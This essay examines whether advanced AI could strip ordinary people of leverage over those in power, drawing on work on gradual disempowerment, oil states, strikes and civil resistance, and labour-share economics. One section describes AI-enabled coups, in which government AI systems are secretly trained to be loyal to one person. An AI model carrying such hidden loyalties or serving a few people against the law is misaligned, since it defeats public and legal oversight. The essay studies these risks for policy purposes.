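# Shaping the transition to advanced AI while the public still has leverage, and judging which shifts of power can be undone

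## The question and the argument in five steps

Governments and companies depend on a great many people. Workers make what companies sell, taxpayers fund most of what governments do, and soldiers, police officers and civil servants carry out orders they could refuse. Since about 2022, a small group of economists and AI researchers has argued that this dependence is a large part of why ordinary people have any influence over those in power, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could end it. The few people who controlled the AI systems might then hold power that would be very hard to take back. If this is right, it matters when a society decides who controls AI and who benefits from it, because the public may be able to insist on its share now but not later.

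Running Amazon takes about 1.5 million people, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose that a company of that size could run on a few hundred employees and many AI systems, that a handful of such companies paid nearly all of a country's taxes, and that the country's police and army consisted mostly of machines. The people in charge would no longer need most of the public's work, taxes or obedience. Elections and courts would presumably still exist, and some of the people in charge would have consciences. The question is whether that would be enough to make them listen to the public.

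### Who made the argument

The economic core of the argument is bargaining power. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes AI that augments people from AI that automates their work. Augmentation lets people do things they could not do before, so they stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power. Automation copies what they already do, so their incomes come to depend on the decisions of whoever controls the technology. In the trap of the title, people without power have no way left to improve their position.

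In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. They left open how likely such institutions are.

Most of the rest appeared in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the point from wages to states and culture. It argued that competition alone could push people out of one role after another without anyone intending it, and that institutions that serve people partly because they depend on them would then serve them less and less. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) added a comparison with oil states, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examined the sudden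 version, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Hadshar's profile then combined these ideas into three routes (power grabs, extreme wealth, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on) and argued that each could make the others easier.

Some of the same names recur in this list, so agreement between these works may be weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working on the problem. The works also disagree about where power would end up. Kulveit and colleagues think it might pass to AI systems, with no human in control, whereas Hadshar's profile covers only power held by a few people. The argument about public leverage is mainly about power held by a few people.

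### What the terms mean

Power is the ability to bring about what you want even when others would prefer something else. A nurse whom a hospital cannot easily replace has more power over her own rota than an agency nurse whom it could replace by Monday.

Political economists distinguish formal (*de jure*) power, which laws and institutions assign, from actual (*de facto*) power, which comes from resources, force or the ability to organise. A tenant may have a legal right to a working boiler, but that right may get her very little if the landlord knows she can't afford a lawyer or another flat. If every tenant in the building withholds rent at once, they may get a working boiler without going to court. The vote is the most important formal power most people have, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could keep it while losing actual power. Citizens would still elect politicians,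 but the politicians would turn to AI systems to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is.

Power concentration happens when a small group that others cannot check makes a growing share of the important decisions. In a tennis club, for example, the same three people may come to look after the bank account, the membership list and the keys, and after some years the annual meeting merely approves what they have already done. The 80,000 Hours profile reserves its own term for a world in which a handful of people make *all* of the important decisions. It notes that even a successful coup in the most powerful country would fall short of that, since no single institution makes all of those decisions today. Its figures show how far off this extreme still is. No country earns more than about a quarter of world output, and the revenue of Walmart, the largest company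 by that measure, equals about 0.6 per cent of it. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, which GDP does not count twice. But a good deal of concentration already exists without AI, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

Advanced AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people and more cheaply. At a firm with twelve people in its accounts department, for example, software could keep the books at least as well for less than their combined salaries, and much the same would be true for the firm's lawyers, drivers and warehouse staff. The definition includes cost because a system that matched a bookkeeper at ten times her salary would leave her bargaining position roughly unchanged. Finnveden and colleagues assume something stronger, a system that can do *all*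 tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The difference between "most" and "all" could be important, because the remaining work might be exactly what gives people leverage over those in power.

No AI system of late 2026 clearly meets the definition, but systems have quickly come closer. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put it at least at 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR does not consider its present tasks a reliable test beyond that length. These are mostly software tasks with a clear finish, so the results don't show that AI could do work such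 as running a hospital ward. Forecasts differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, provided that it arrives before 2100, on a demanding definition that covers mainly non-physical occupations. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. An older survey, cited by 80,000 Hours, suggests that forecasts differ partly because of how the question is worded. AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the automation of all occupations at 2116.

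### The five steps

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. Much of the public's influence rests on being indispensable. On Drago and Laine's account, states and companies take trouble over people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power.
2. Advanced AI could greatly reduce the need for people. AI systems could do the work, their profits could supply the tax revenue, and an automated army would contain no conscripts who might refuse an order.
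3. Power that concentrates afterwards would be hard to reverse. If machines did all of the economic and military work, 80,000 Hours argues, strikes and uprisings would lose their force.
4. Rules that a society settles beforehand can still bind afterwards. A law that spread the ownership of AI companies, for instance, would have to go on working when the people who benefit from it could no longer make much trouble over its repeal.
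5. People know enough to act now instead of waiting. They would have to know enough about which rules help, and about how much time remains, for early action to beat later and better-informed action.

The conclusion is that societies should settle the main rules about AI while the public still has leverage, meaning that ordinary people can still damage the interests of those in power or refuse them something they need.

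The conclusion follows only if every step holds. The public's influence may rest mainly on something other than being indispensable, such as the vote or a widespread belief that governments should answer to citizens. If so, automation would leave most of that influence intact. Drago and Laine partly grant this, since they list the moral and political changes of the Enlightenment, along with incentives, among the reasons states came to care more about their people. AI may also stall, or people may move into work that complements it, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Those in power would then still need the public, and there would be no deadline.

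Suppose instead that the public does lose its leverage, but that concentrated power proves fairly easy to break up. A society could then wait and repair the damage later, with far better information than anyone has now. And if early rules lapse as soon as they become inconvenient, writing them achieves little. It would make more sense to keep people indispensable, which is close to what Brynjolfsson proposes. He wants governments to remove the tax and other incentives that favour automation over augmentation.

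The argument's supporters sound least sure about the fifth step. 80,000 Hours warns that some remedies could backfire. More government oversight of AI companies, for example, might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. The profile ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but advises most people, for now, to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly. That advice suggests limited confidence about which rules to pass this year, although the profile also lists measures that look useful on almost any view, such as protection for whistleblowers and audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems.

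A chain of five steps is also weaker than it seems. If the steps were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. One in three may well be enough to justify action when so much is at stake, since people insure their houses against far smaller risks. But the steps are not independent, and two of them are in tension.

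If people's influence depends on their being indispensable, it is unclear why a rule should survive once they no longer are. A government keeps to an inconvenient law largely because somebody can punish it for breaking the law, and if the argument is right, those who can do so now are about to lose the means. A stronger case for the first step is therefore also a reason to doubt that the fourth will work. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the person who makes it will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

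Brynjolfsson gives an example from trade policy. Economists proposed that countries open their markets and then compensate the workers and regions that lost out. He writes that as the winners gained power, they went back on the compensation. The bargain failed even though the workers had kept their votes and many still had jobs to bargain with. Their backlash helped bring in new tariffs, a response that people without leverage could not make.

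Drago and Laine offer Norway as a contrary case. It had a stable democracy and a capable, fairly honest civil service before it found oil, and those institutions survived. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, and the benefits have gone to the population at large. This is evidence that institutions built before a windfall can govern it afterwards. But it does not fully test the fourth step, because Norwegians never became dispensable. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and people still staffed the ministries, the police and the oil platforms.

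There may be ways around this difficulty. An early rule could change who holds actual power later, rather than only make a promise, for example by giving many people part-ownership of AI systems before those systems become decisive. Finnveden and colleagues raise the stranger possibility that rival groups could agree on a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it, so that the rule would no longer depend on anyone's continued goodwill. Either way, the word "much" in the first step is important, because influence must depend heavily enough on being indispensable that losing this would be a disaster, but not so completely that nothing else could hold a rule in place.

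## What gives the public a hold over those in power

How much leverage people have depends on how much those in power would lose by refusing them. Suppose a city's bus drivers want a pay rise that would cost the council £2 million. A strike would cost the council £10 million, and the councillors think there is a 30 per cent chance that the drivers would strike. Refusing would then cost the council £3 million on average, so the council does better to grant the rise, even if no councillor cares about the drivers. If a contractor could run half of the routes, a strike would cost only £5 million and refusing would cost £1.5 million on average, so the council would do better to refuse.

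People have leverage on a demand when p × L > C. Here p is the chance that enough of them act together if those in power refuse, L is what those in power would then lose, after finding replacements and punishing the organisers, and C is what those in power would lose by giving way. The inequality deliberately leaves out rulers' consciences and mistakes, because leverage is what people could still get from a ruler who did not care about them.

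Leverage is different from legal rights. In early 2018 teachers across West Virginia went on strike, although state law bars public employees from striking, and won a 5 per cent pay rise. A shop assistant who had the legal right to strike but did so alone would probably gain nothing. Reddy (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*, argues that the effect of legal restrictions on strikes has always depended on the wider political economy. A century ago American unions struck despite massive legal repression. Many of those strikes looked like failures at the time, but they showed the country how much was at stake in the treatment of workers.

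People can also be well off without leverage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future United States in which nobody has a job and candidates compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Those voters would presumably live well as long as the oligarchs found it convenient. Poor people can have a good deal of leverage if others depend on their work. The country relied on grocery, warehouse and meatpacking workers for food during the pandemic, and when they walked out, employers often gave them masks, gloves and hazard pay immediately, according to the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*).

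Popularity gives a group leverage only if other people will put up with some trouble for its sake. A state school sells nothing, so a teachers' strike costs the state no revenue, but it may lose the governor the votes of angry parents. Popular strikers are in effect using the voters' leverage. Hertel Fernandez, Naidu and Reich (2019) note that public opinion often decides strikes, especially in the public sector, and that union leaders therefore try to convince the public that its interests match those of the strikers.

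### Work, spending and taxes

People can withhold something effectively only if enough of them act together, but each would rather let the others take the risk. In *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2004) concede that there is no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together, which may be why revolts often take governments by surprise.

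When people withhold their work, a company loses sales and a government loses services. Hadshar's claim that a ruler can lock up a worker but cannot seize her labour is a little too strong, since slave owners and labour camps have taken plenty of labour by force. But force works best for jobs a guard can watch, such as cutting cane, and works badly for nursing or bookkeeping, where a reluctant worker can quietly do a lot of damage. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike because the government would not close the border with mainland China. According to Chenoweth, the strike forced the government to shut all but three checkpoints.

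When people stop spending, sellers lose revenue, but this puts pressure on a ruler mainly if the sellers pass it on. Boycotts therefore seem to work well against businesses but slowly against governments. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers were most of the bus company's customers, and from December 1955 they stayed off the buses for more than a year. The company lost heavily, but the city held out until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated seating. In South Africa, by contrast, many white business owners came out in support of the movement against apartheid after waves of strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions.

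Rulers who cannot collect taxes cannot pay soldiers or anyone else. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. Few employees today could refuse to pay income tax, because employers deduct it from their wages. Refusal is easier when the state has to collect from each household. In 1990, millions of people in Britain did not pay the new poll tax, and the government replaced it three years later. But taxation now mostly gives people influence less directly. A government that depends on taxes from wages and shopping loses money when its people are ill, idle or abroad, so it has a financial reason to keep them healthy and at work.

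If that reason matters, governments that get their money elsewhere should treat their people differently. A rentier state is one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found at least some support for three explanations: oil governments could tax little and spend generously, which dampened demands for a say; they could afford more repression; and oil wealth did not move people into industrial and service jobs, where they might have gained education and learned to organise.

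Comparing countries in this way is difficult because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their estimates pointed towards more democracy. On this view, lasting features of a country, such as a weak state, could explain both its dictatorship and its dependence on oil.

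Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that such long histories mix two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of it, and they found that oil wealth made a move to democracy less likely only after that. This fits the rentier theory, which predicts that oil does political harm when the ruler gets the money. The reply seems persuasive to a degree, but it leaves the theory resting on a few decades of data. The claim is also about dictatorships lasting longer, and does not imply that a democracy that strikes oil will stop being one.

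### Soldiers, officials and voters

A ruler whose soldiers and officials stop obeying can no longer break strikes or collect taxes. If rulers grant rights in exchange for obedience, mass armies should have helped to bring about mass voting. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined this for countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars, and it had no link to other democratic reforms.

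That looks like rulers trading the right to vote for military service when they most needed soldiers. But a sense of fairness could also explain it, since many people think it wrong to send men to die for a state in which they have no say. War would strengthen both motives, so the finding fits either explanation.

Evidence on the fear of revolt is somewhat clearer. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government felt. Their summary for Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe went with 75 per cent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. If a country had one chance in ten of reform, this would raise it to about one in six. The effect was stronger where countries were close or shared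 a language. This pattern may not be due to fear alone, however, because news of a revolution also spreads ideas, which travel best between neighbours who understand each other.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski went further back and wider in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), with data on the whole world since representative institutions began. Poorer classes mostly fought their way in. Both the statistics and the explicit statements of politicians at the time suggest that elites extended the vote to them in response to revolutionary threats. (Acemoglu and Robinson have a well-known model of why elites would give such people votes and not just money.)

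People who have the vote can use it to remove a ruler from office. Voting is much easier than striking, since it takes each person an hour and nobody loses a day's pay. But it only works if officials count the ballots honestly, judges uphold the result, and soldiers take their orders from the winner. In *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, Cebul (2025) describes how Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed most restraints on executive power in Turkey while elections stayed fairly competitive. Turkish voters kept a real but much weaker hold on him.

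### When people refuse together

Protest can activate several of these sources of leverage at once. A march puts little pressure on a ruler beyond a day of blocked traffic, unless it persuades workers to stop working, businesses to change sides or police to disobey orders.

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and discernibly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Where the regime cracked down violently, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully, and large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances.

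Defections happened in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have changed sides instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. They also warn that their list probably overrepresents successful campaigns, since a movement that the police crush in its first week is rarely recorded. Chenoweth argues that the advantage of nonviolent campaigns remains after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, in response to the objection that such campaigns may mainly arise where the regime is already weak.

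The later record is less encouraging. Using data to 2019 and a stricter deadline for success, one year from a campaign's peak, Chenoweth found that 51 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeded. These averages obscure a steep fall in success rates over time.

| | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average share of the population taking part at the peak |
|---|---|---|
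| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 1.3% |

Violent campaigns did even worse, succeeding only 8 per cent of the time in the last decade. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010. This figure covers a different set of movements, so it does not continue the series in the table.

In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. They had become smaller and relied too much on demonstrations, which social media make easy to call, and too little on strikes. More than half of the movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third. In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth gave more weight to the fact that security forces were defecting less often. Governments had learned to keep soldiers and police from sympathizing with crowds,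 to purge officers of doubtful loyalty and to bring in foreign troops or mercenaries. In terms of the inequality, rulers had reduced L without advanced AI, by making the people who might refuse easier to replace.

*Striking it Free?* (2017) comes closest to testing whether campaigns succeed because their members are needed or just because they are numerous. Campaigns that national trade unions joined were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. A large turnout also went with short-term success, but it had no robust link to avoiding failure or to later democracy. This fits the idea that unions matter because the state partly depends on their members. But unions also have local branches, experienced organisers and a national structure, which might help a movement do better even if nobody needed its members' work.

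### Influence without being needed

Pensioners seem to be the clearest counterexample. Most have stopped working, so they cannot strike, and armies do not need them as soldiers. Yet Britain's state pension usually rises each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. In 2024 the government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners. It lost heavily in local elections the following May, and within weeks it restored the payment to roughly three-quarters of pensioners. What pensioners produce explains little of this. They vote in large numbers, and they have the backing of their children, who would otherwise have to support them, and of younger voters who expect to grow old.

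So a group can have influence without being needed for its work, but this is harder to claim for a whole population. British pensioners live among people who do the work, pay most of the taxes, staff the courts and polling stations, and would object if a government stopped holding elections. If everyone were in the pensioners' position except the few who ran things, the public would have only those few people's leverage to rely on.

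The evidence in *Conquered or Granted?* suggests that electoral considerations explain women's suffrage better than revolutionary threats do. A party that expected women to vote for it had a reason to give them the vote. But politicians needed women's votes only because the rules already made votes the way to win office. Institutions can therefore make politicians need people whom the economy or the army could do without, as long as rivals compete for office and the losers accept the result.

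Some groups have won rights mostly by persuasion. In 2015 Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in a referendum, by 62 per cent to 38. Gay couples were too few to force the change, and most of the people who voted for it gained nothing themselves. The majority also gave up very little. Persuasion probably works less well when others would have to give up a lot, for example when a group asks for a big share of the national income.

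The rulers of the Gulf monarchies come closer to being able to do without their citizens altogether. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and whom the state can send home. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) warns that states which live on resource income lose their reason to look after people, citing Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, and says that most citizens there live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with the free health care and public-sector jobs that Saudi and Omani citizens enjoy. When revolts spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending to keep people quiet, which he would hardly have done if he had felt completely safe.

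But the money did not give people a say in government. In 2011 a mass movement in Bahrain asked for one. More than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak, well above the 3.5 per cent that activists had come to treat as a guarantee of victory, but the movement decisively failed, according to *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024). Saudi Arabia had sent troops. Kuwaitis are among the richest people in the region, but in May 2024 their emir dissolved an elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

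Norway has oil wealth per person comparable to that of the Gulf states and a parliament that nobody can dissolve, but its government has always needed its people. The Gulf states never had strong democratic institutions. Neither case shows what would happen to a well-established democracy whose rulers could do without most of its people.

### How much depends on being needed

In an ordinary year in a settled democracy, institutions and norms probably account for most of the public's influence. British pensioners needed no threat beyond their votes. Harvard Magazine reports that the chance of a democracy collapsing in any year is minuscule.

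Cebul concludes that even well-designed institutions need organised defenders when someone in power attacks them. The magazine cites a study of 96 episodes of democratic backsliding between 1900 and 2019, in which nearly 70 per cent of the countries ended up under outright authoritarian rule. In Turkey the government attacked the press and the opposition throughout Erdoğan's rule, but seriously tried to undermine key institutions only after about a decade. This suggests that courts and civil services are easier to capture once a government has weakened the people who might defend them. Nonviolent campaigns delayed or reversed the erosion of democracy in Ecuador, Guatemala, Slovakia and South Korea, and failed in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

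This defence also depends partly on elections. Cebul thinks protest movements in eroding democracies must usually work with political parties and win elections, which takes broad support more than an ability to stop the trains. Being needed is therefore only part of the public's defence, even in a crisis. It seems to be a large part of what keeps the vote meaningful when a ruler would like to ignore it, though nobody has measured how large.

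The two are also hard to separate because norms act through people. In 2000, Serbs from across the country came to Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, and police officers outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on them. Some of the officers said later that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Family feeling and ordinary decency probably saved lives that day, and neither depended on a union calling a strike. But they mattered only because Milošević had to rely on human police officers, who could have friends and relatives among the protesters.

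## Whether advanced AI would take that hold away

A police officer who refuses an order can stop a ruler only if the ruler has nobody else to send. The leverage of nurses, bus drivers and tax clerks also depends largely on being hard to replace. Advanced AI could replace most of these workers at the same time, and they could lose their leverage even if they did not become poor.

### Higher pay and less bargaining power

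Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily machines can replace workers. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers, firms use about σ per cent more machines per worker. The number is low for ordinary lorries, because each one needs a driver, and high for lorries that drive themselves.

A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes with given amounts of capital and labour. Older models often used a version, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is exactly 1. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, the labour share then stays the same whatever happens to technology, so these models could not show machines gaining at workers' expense. Economists therefore turned to a function in which σ can take any constant value:

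Y = [0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × N^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital (including AI systems) and N is the work people do. When K and N are both 1, workers receive 60 per cent of income, roughly the share Kulveit and colleagues report for the United States over the past century. For each unit of labour or capital they supply, workers and owners are paid what one more unit would add to output.

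In the next case, K rises 100-fold and N stays at 1. If σ is 2, then r is ½ and the part in square brackets is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6. The labour share falls to 0.6/4.6, or about 13 per cent. But output rises to 4.6², or about 21 times its old level, so the wage is 4.6 times what it was. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the part in square brackets is 0.4/100 + 0.6 = 0.604. The labour share rises to 0.6/0.604, which is more than 99 per cent.

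The same formula shows what would happen if everybody stopped working. With σ at 2, machines can make some things on their own. Before the change, a complete walkout would cut the owners' income from 0.4 to 0.16. After the change, it would cut their income from 18.4 to 16.

| | At the start | Capital × 100, σ = 0.5 | Capital × 100, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.7 | 21.2 |
| Wage, compared with the start | 1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
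| Labour share | 60% | 99% | 13% |
| Income the owners lose in a complete walkout | 100% if σ = 0.5, 60% if σ = 2 | 100% | 13% |

Workers in the last column are paid 4.6 times as much as before, but a walkout threatens little more than a fifth as much of the owners' income as it did. They also earn more than the workers in the middle column, even though nothing would get made without those workers. Pay is therefore a misleading guide to workers' leverage, and the labour share is a better one, at least in this example.

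The outcome depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value for advanced AI. In a more detailed model, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers the labour share whenever σ between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only when σ is above about 3. Between those values, people would get richer while becoming less necessary. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that economists dispute whether σ is above 1 even now, and that it may not be stable. Past estimates may also be a poor guide, because they come from machines that needed operators. Advanced AI, by definition, could do most of the operators' work too, which suggests a high σ.

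### Would people still have work that matters?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, works out what would happen if AI could do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing (energy, logistics, science, defence), from accessory work, which an economy can keep at a fixed amount while everything else grows (perhaps fine dining, crafts or literature). Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, since otherwise the fixed number of people doing it would hold back everything else. From then on, output is roughly

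Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything workers do, and A is a constant. People and computers now simply add up. Q keeps growing and H does not, so the labour share, which is at most H/(Q + H), shrinks towards zero. "If tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice," Restrepo writes.

He also argues that wages as a whole would end up higher than before, because otherwise workers could move to a zone without AI and earn what they used to. But he concedes that the argument fails if workers need some limited resource that the AI economy also uses. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Whether people could keep enough land to live on would then depend on property law, and so partly on the leverage they had lost.

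This limit could be a long way off even after AI can do everything. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the computers are equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while the world has about 3.5 billion workers. Computing power would have to grow at least 35,000-fold to match the workers' brains. However, the figure for computers dates from 2023, and a machine may need far less than a brain's worth of computing to do someone's job.

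Comparative advantage, which economists often cite in answer to fears of mass unemployment, protects employment much better than it protects leverage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still employ him, because typing would take time she could spend operating. In the same way, people might keep jobs that AI could do better, as long as computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses. Restrepo accepts that people would still have jobs. But the secretary's wage could not rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace him, and if he quit, the surgeon would buy that computing power and lose almost nothing.

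Physical work is a more serious obstacle. If AI could do all of an engineering firm's office work but nobody had built a robot that could wire a data centre, electricians might be able to stop the whole project, much like the workers in the middle column of the table. But the millions of office workers whom AI had replaced would not share this leverage, and it would last only until robots could do the wiring. Restrepo expects that workers whose jobs are automated last will earn a large premium for a time if computing power is plentiful but applications take time to invent. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Some unions might therefore win their best contracts shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

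People may also prefer to have some work done by other people. Few parents would want a machine to look after a four-year-old all day. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. This goes too far, because parents who still had wages, savings or votes could pay for teachers themselves or make the state do it. But employing human teachers would not by itself give the public much leverage, because the owners of data centres do not depend on schools for other people's children.

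Restrepo lists judicial work among the jobs that might remain human. Judges' salaries are a tiny part of any country's income, but a judge can block a government action if officials obey the ruling. A few thousand such jobs could matter more for leverage than several million in restaurants, which is one reason not to infer leverage directly from the labour share.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

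In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If wages became a smaller share of the economy and AI profits grew, governments would have to collect more from companies. Drago and Laine argue that states would then behave more like oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from natural resources.

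The evidence from oil states is mixed, as Haber and Menaldo's results showed, and AI differs from oil in who controls it. The Saudi government controls its oil, whereas private companies control most AI. A finance minister who got half of her revenue from five companies would have less reason to listen to voters but strong reason to listen to those companies. The leverage that workers and taxpayers lost might therefore pass to the companies' owners, leaving ministers no freer than before.

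The revenue argument also doesn't fully explain why governments look after people. British pensioners cost the state far more than they pay in, yet governments still compete to please them. If governments had less financial reason to look after people, the harm would be greatest where votes count for little. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

A ruler who gave up on persuading people would still need others to carry out his orders. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI systems could read letters, listen to calls and compile files with a small fraction of that staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about what happens when AI systems can also do the work of soldiers and officials. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. If AI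 systems did that work and obeyed a few people, those few would no longer have to win anyone over.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives two versions. In the first, a head of state might openly have government AI systems trained to be loyal to him personally instead of to the law. In the second, the head of an AI company could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that the company sells to the government. The second version is more likely to work if the company is well ahead of its rivals, because the government may then have nobody else to buy from.

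Needing fewer people also makes a plan easier to keep secret. Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs the help of 300 officials, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is about 5 per cent. If software does most of the work and the president needs only 10 officials, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. In reality officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but needing fewer officials would help the president a great deal even if the remaining ones were no more obedient.

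Two things weaken this argument for now. Armies and police forces do a lot of physical work, which AI is worse at than office work, so they would probably need people for longer than tax offices would. An AI system can also be built to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened young conscript would. But whether it did refuse would depend on who had trained it and who could check, whereas human soldiers can refuse without anyone having designed them to.

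### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the public loses influence in one area, using its influence in another to compensate may only move the problem. If wages fall, for example, voters can elect a government that shares out the profits, and if politicians stop listening, newspapers and campaigners can shame them. But suppose AI replaces most workers and the state pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People are no longer poor, but they now depend on the state for their living, and it no longer needs them for revenue. A government that wanted to discourage protest could threaten to cut the payments.

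Influence also spreads from the economy to politics and culture. A company that has grown rich from automation can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour automation, and on advertising that makes it popular. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that kept people in charge of decisions AI makes faster and better would lose customers, and a state that did so would fall behind its rivals.

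Culture is the least obvious of these channels. In the past a movement needed people to spread its ideas, so one that ruined its own followers tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep such a movement's ideas going without many followers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use chatbots, describes an earlier stage, when people will compete with others who work with AI, before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects their members' values poorly, human values could lose influence while people are still nominally doing the work.

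All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for sharing the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That criticism is fair. Hadshar also concedes that if she knew AI would never get better than it was at the time of her interview, she would not be very worried about extreme power concentration, only about the moderate kind.

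The most important objection is that automation does not abolish the vote. If AI put half of a country's workers out of a job, they would still be half of its working-age voters, with a strong common interest in sharing the profits. They might also find it easier to get money than workers do today. In the example with σ at 2, output rises 21-fold, so paying everyone three times the old wage would take less than a tenth of that output. C in the previous section's inequality would be small, and a government might pay to avoid even a little trouble.

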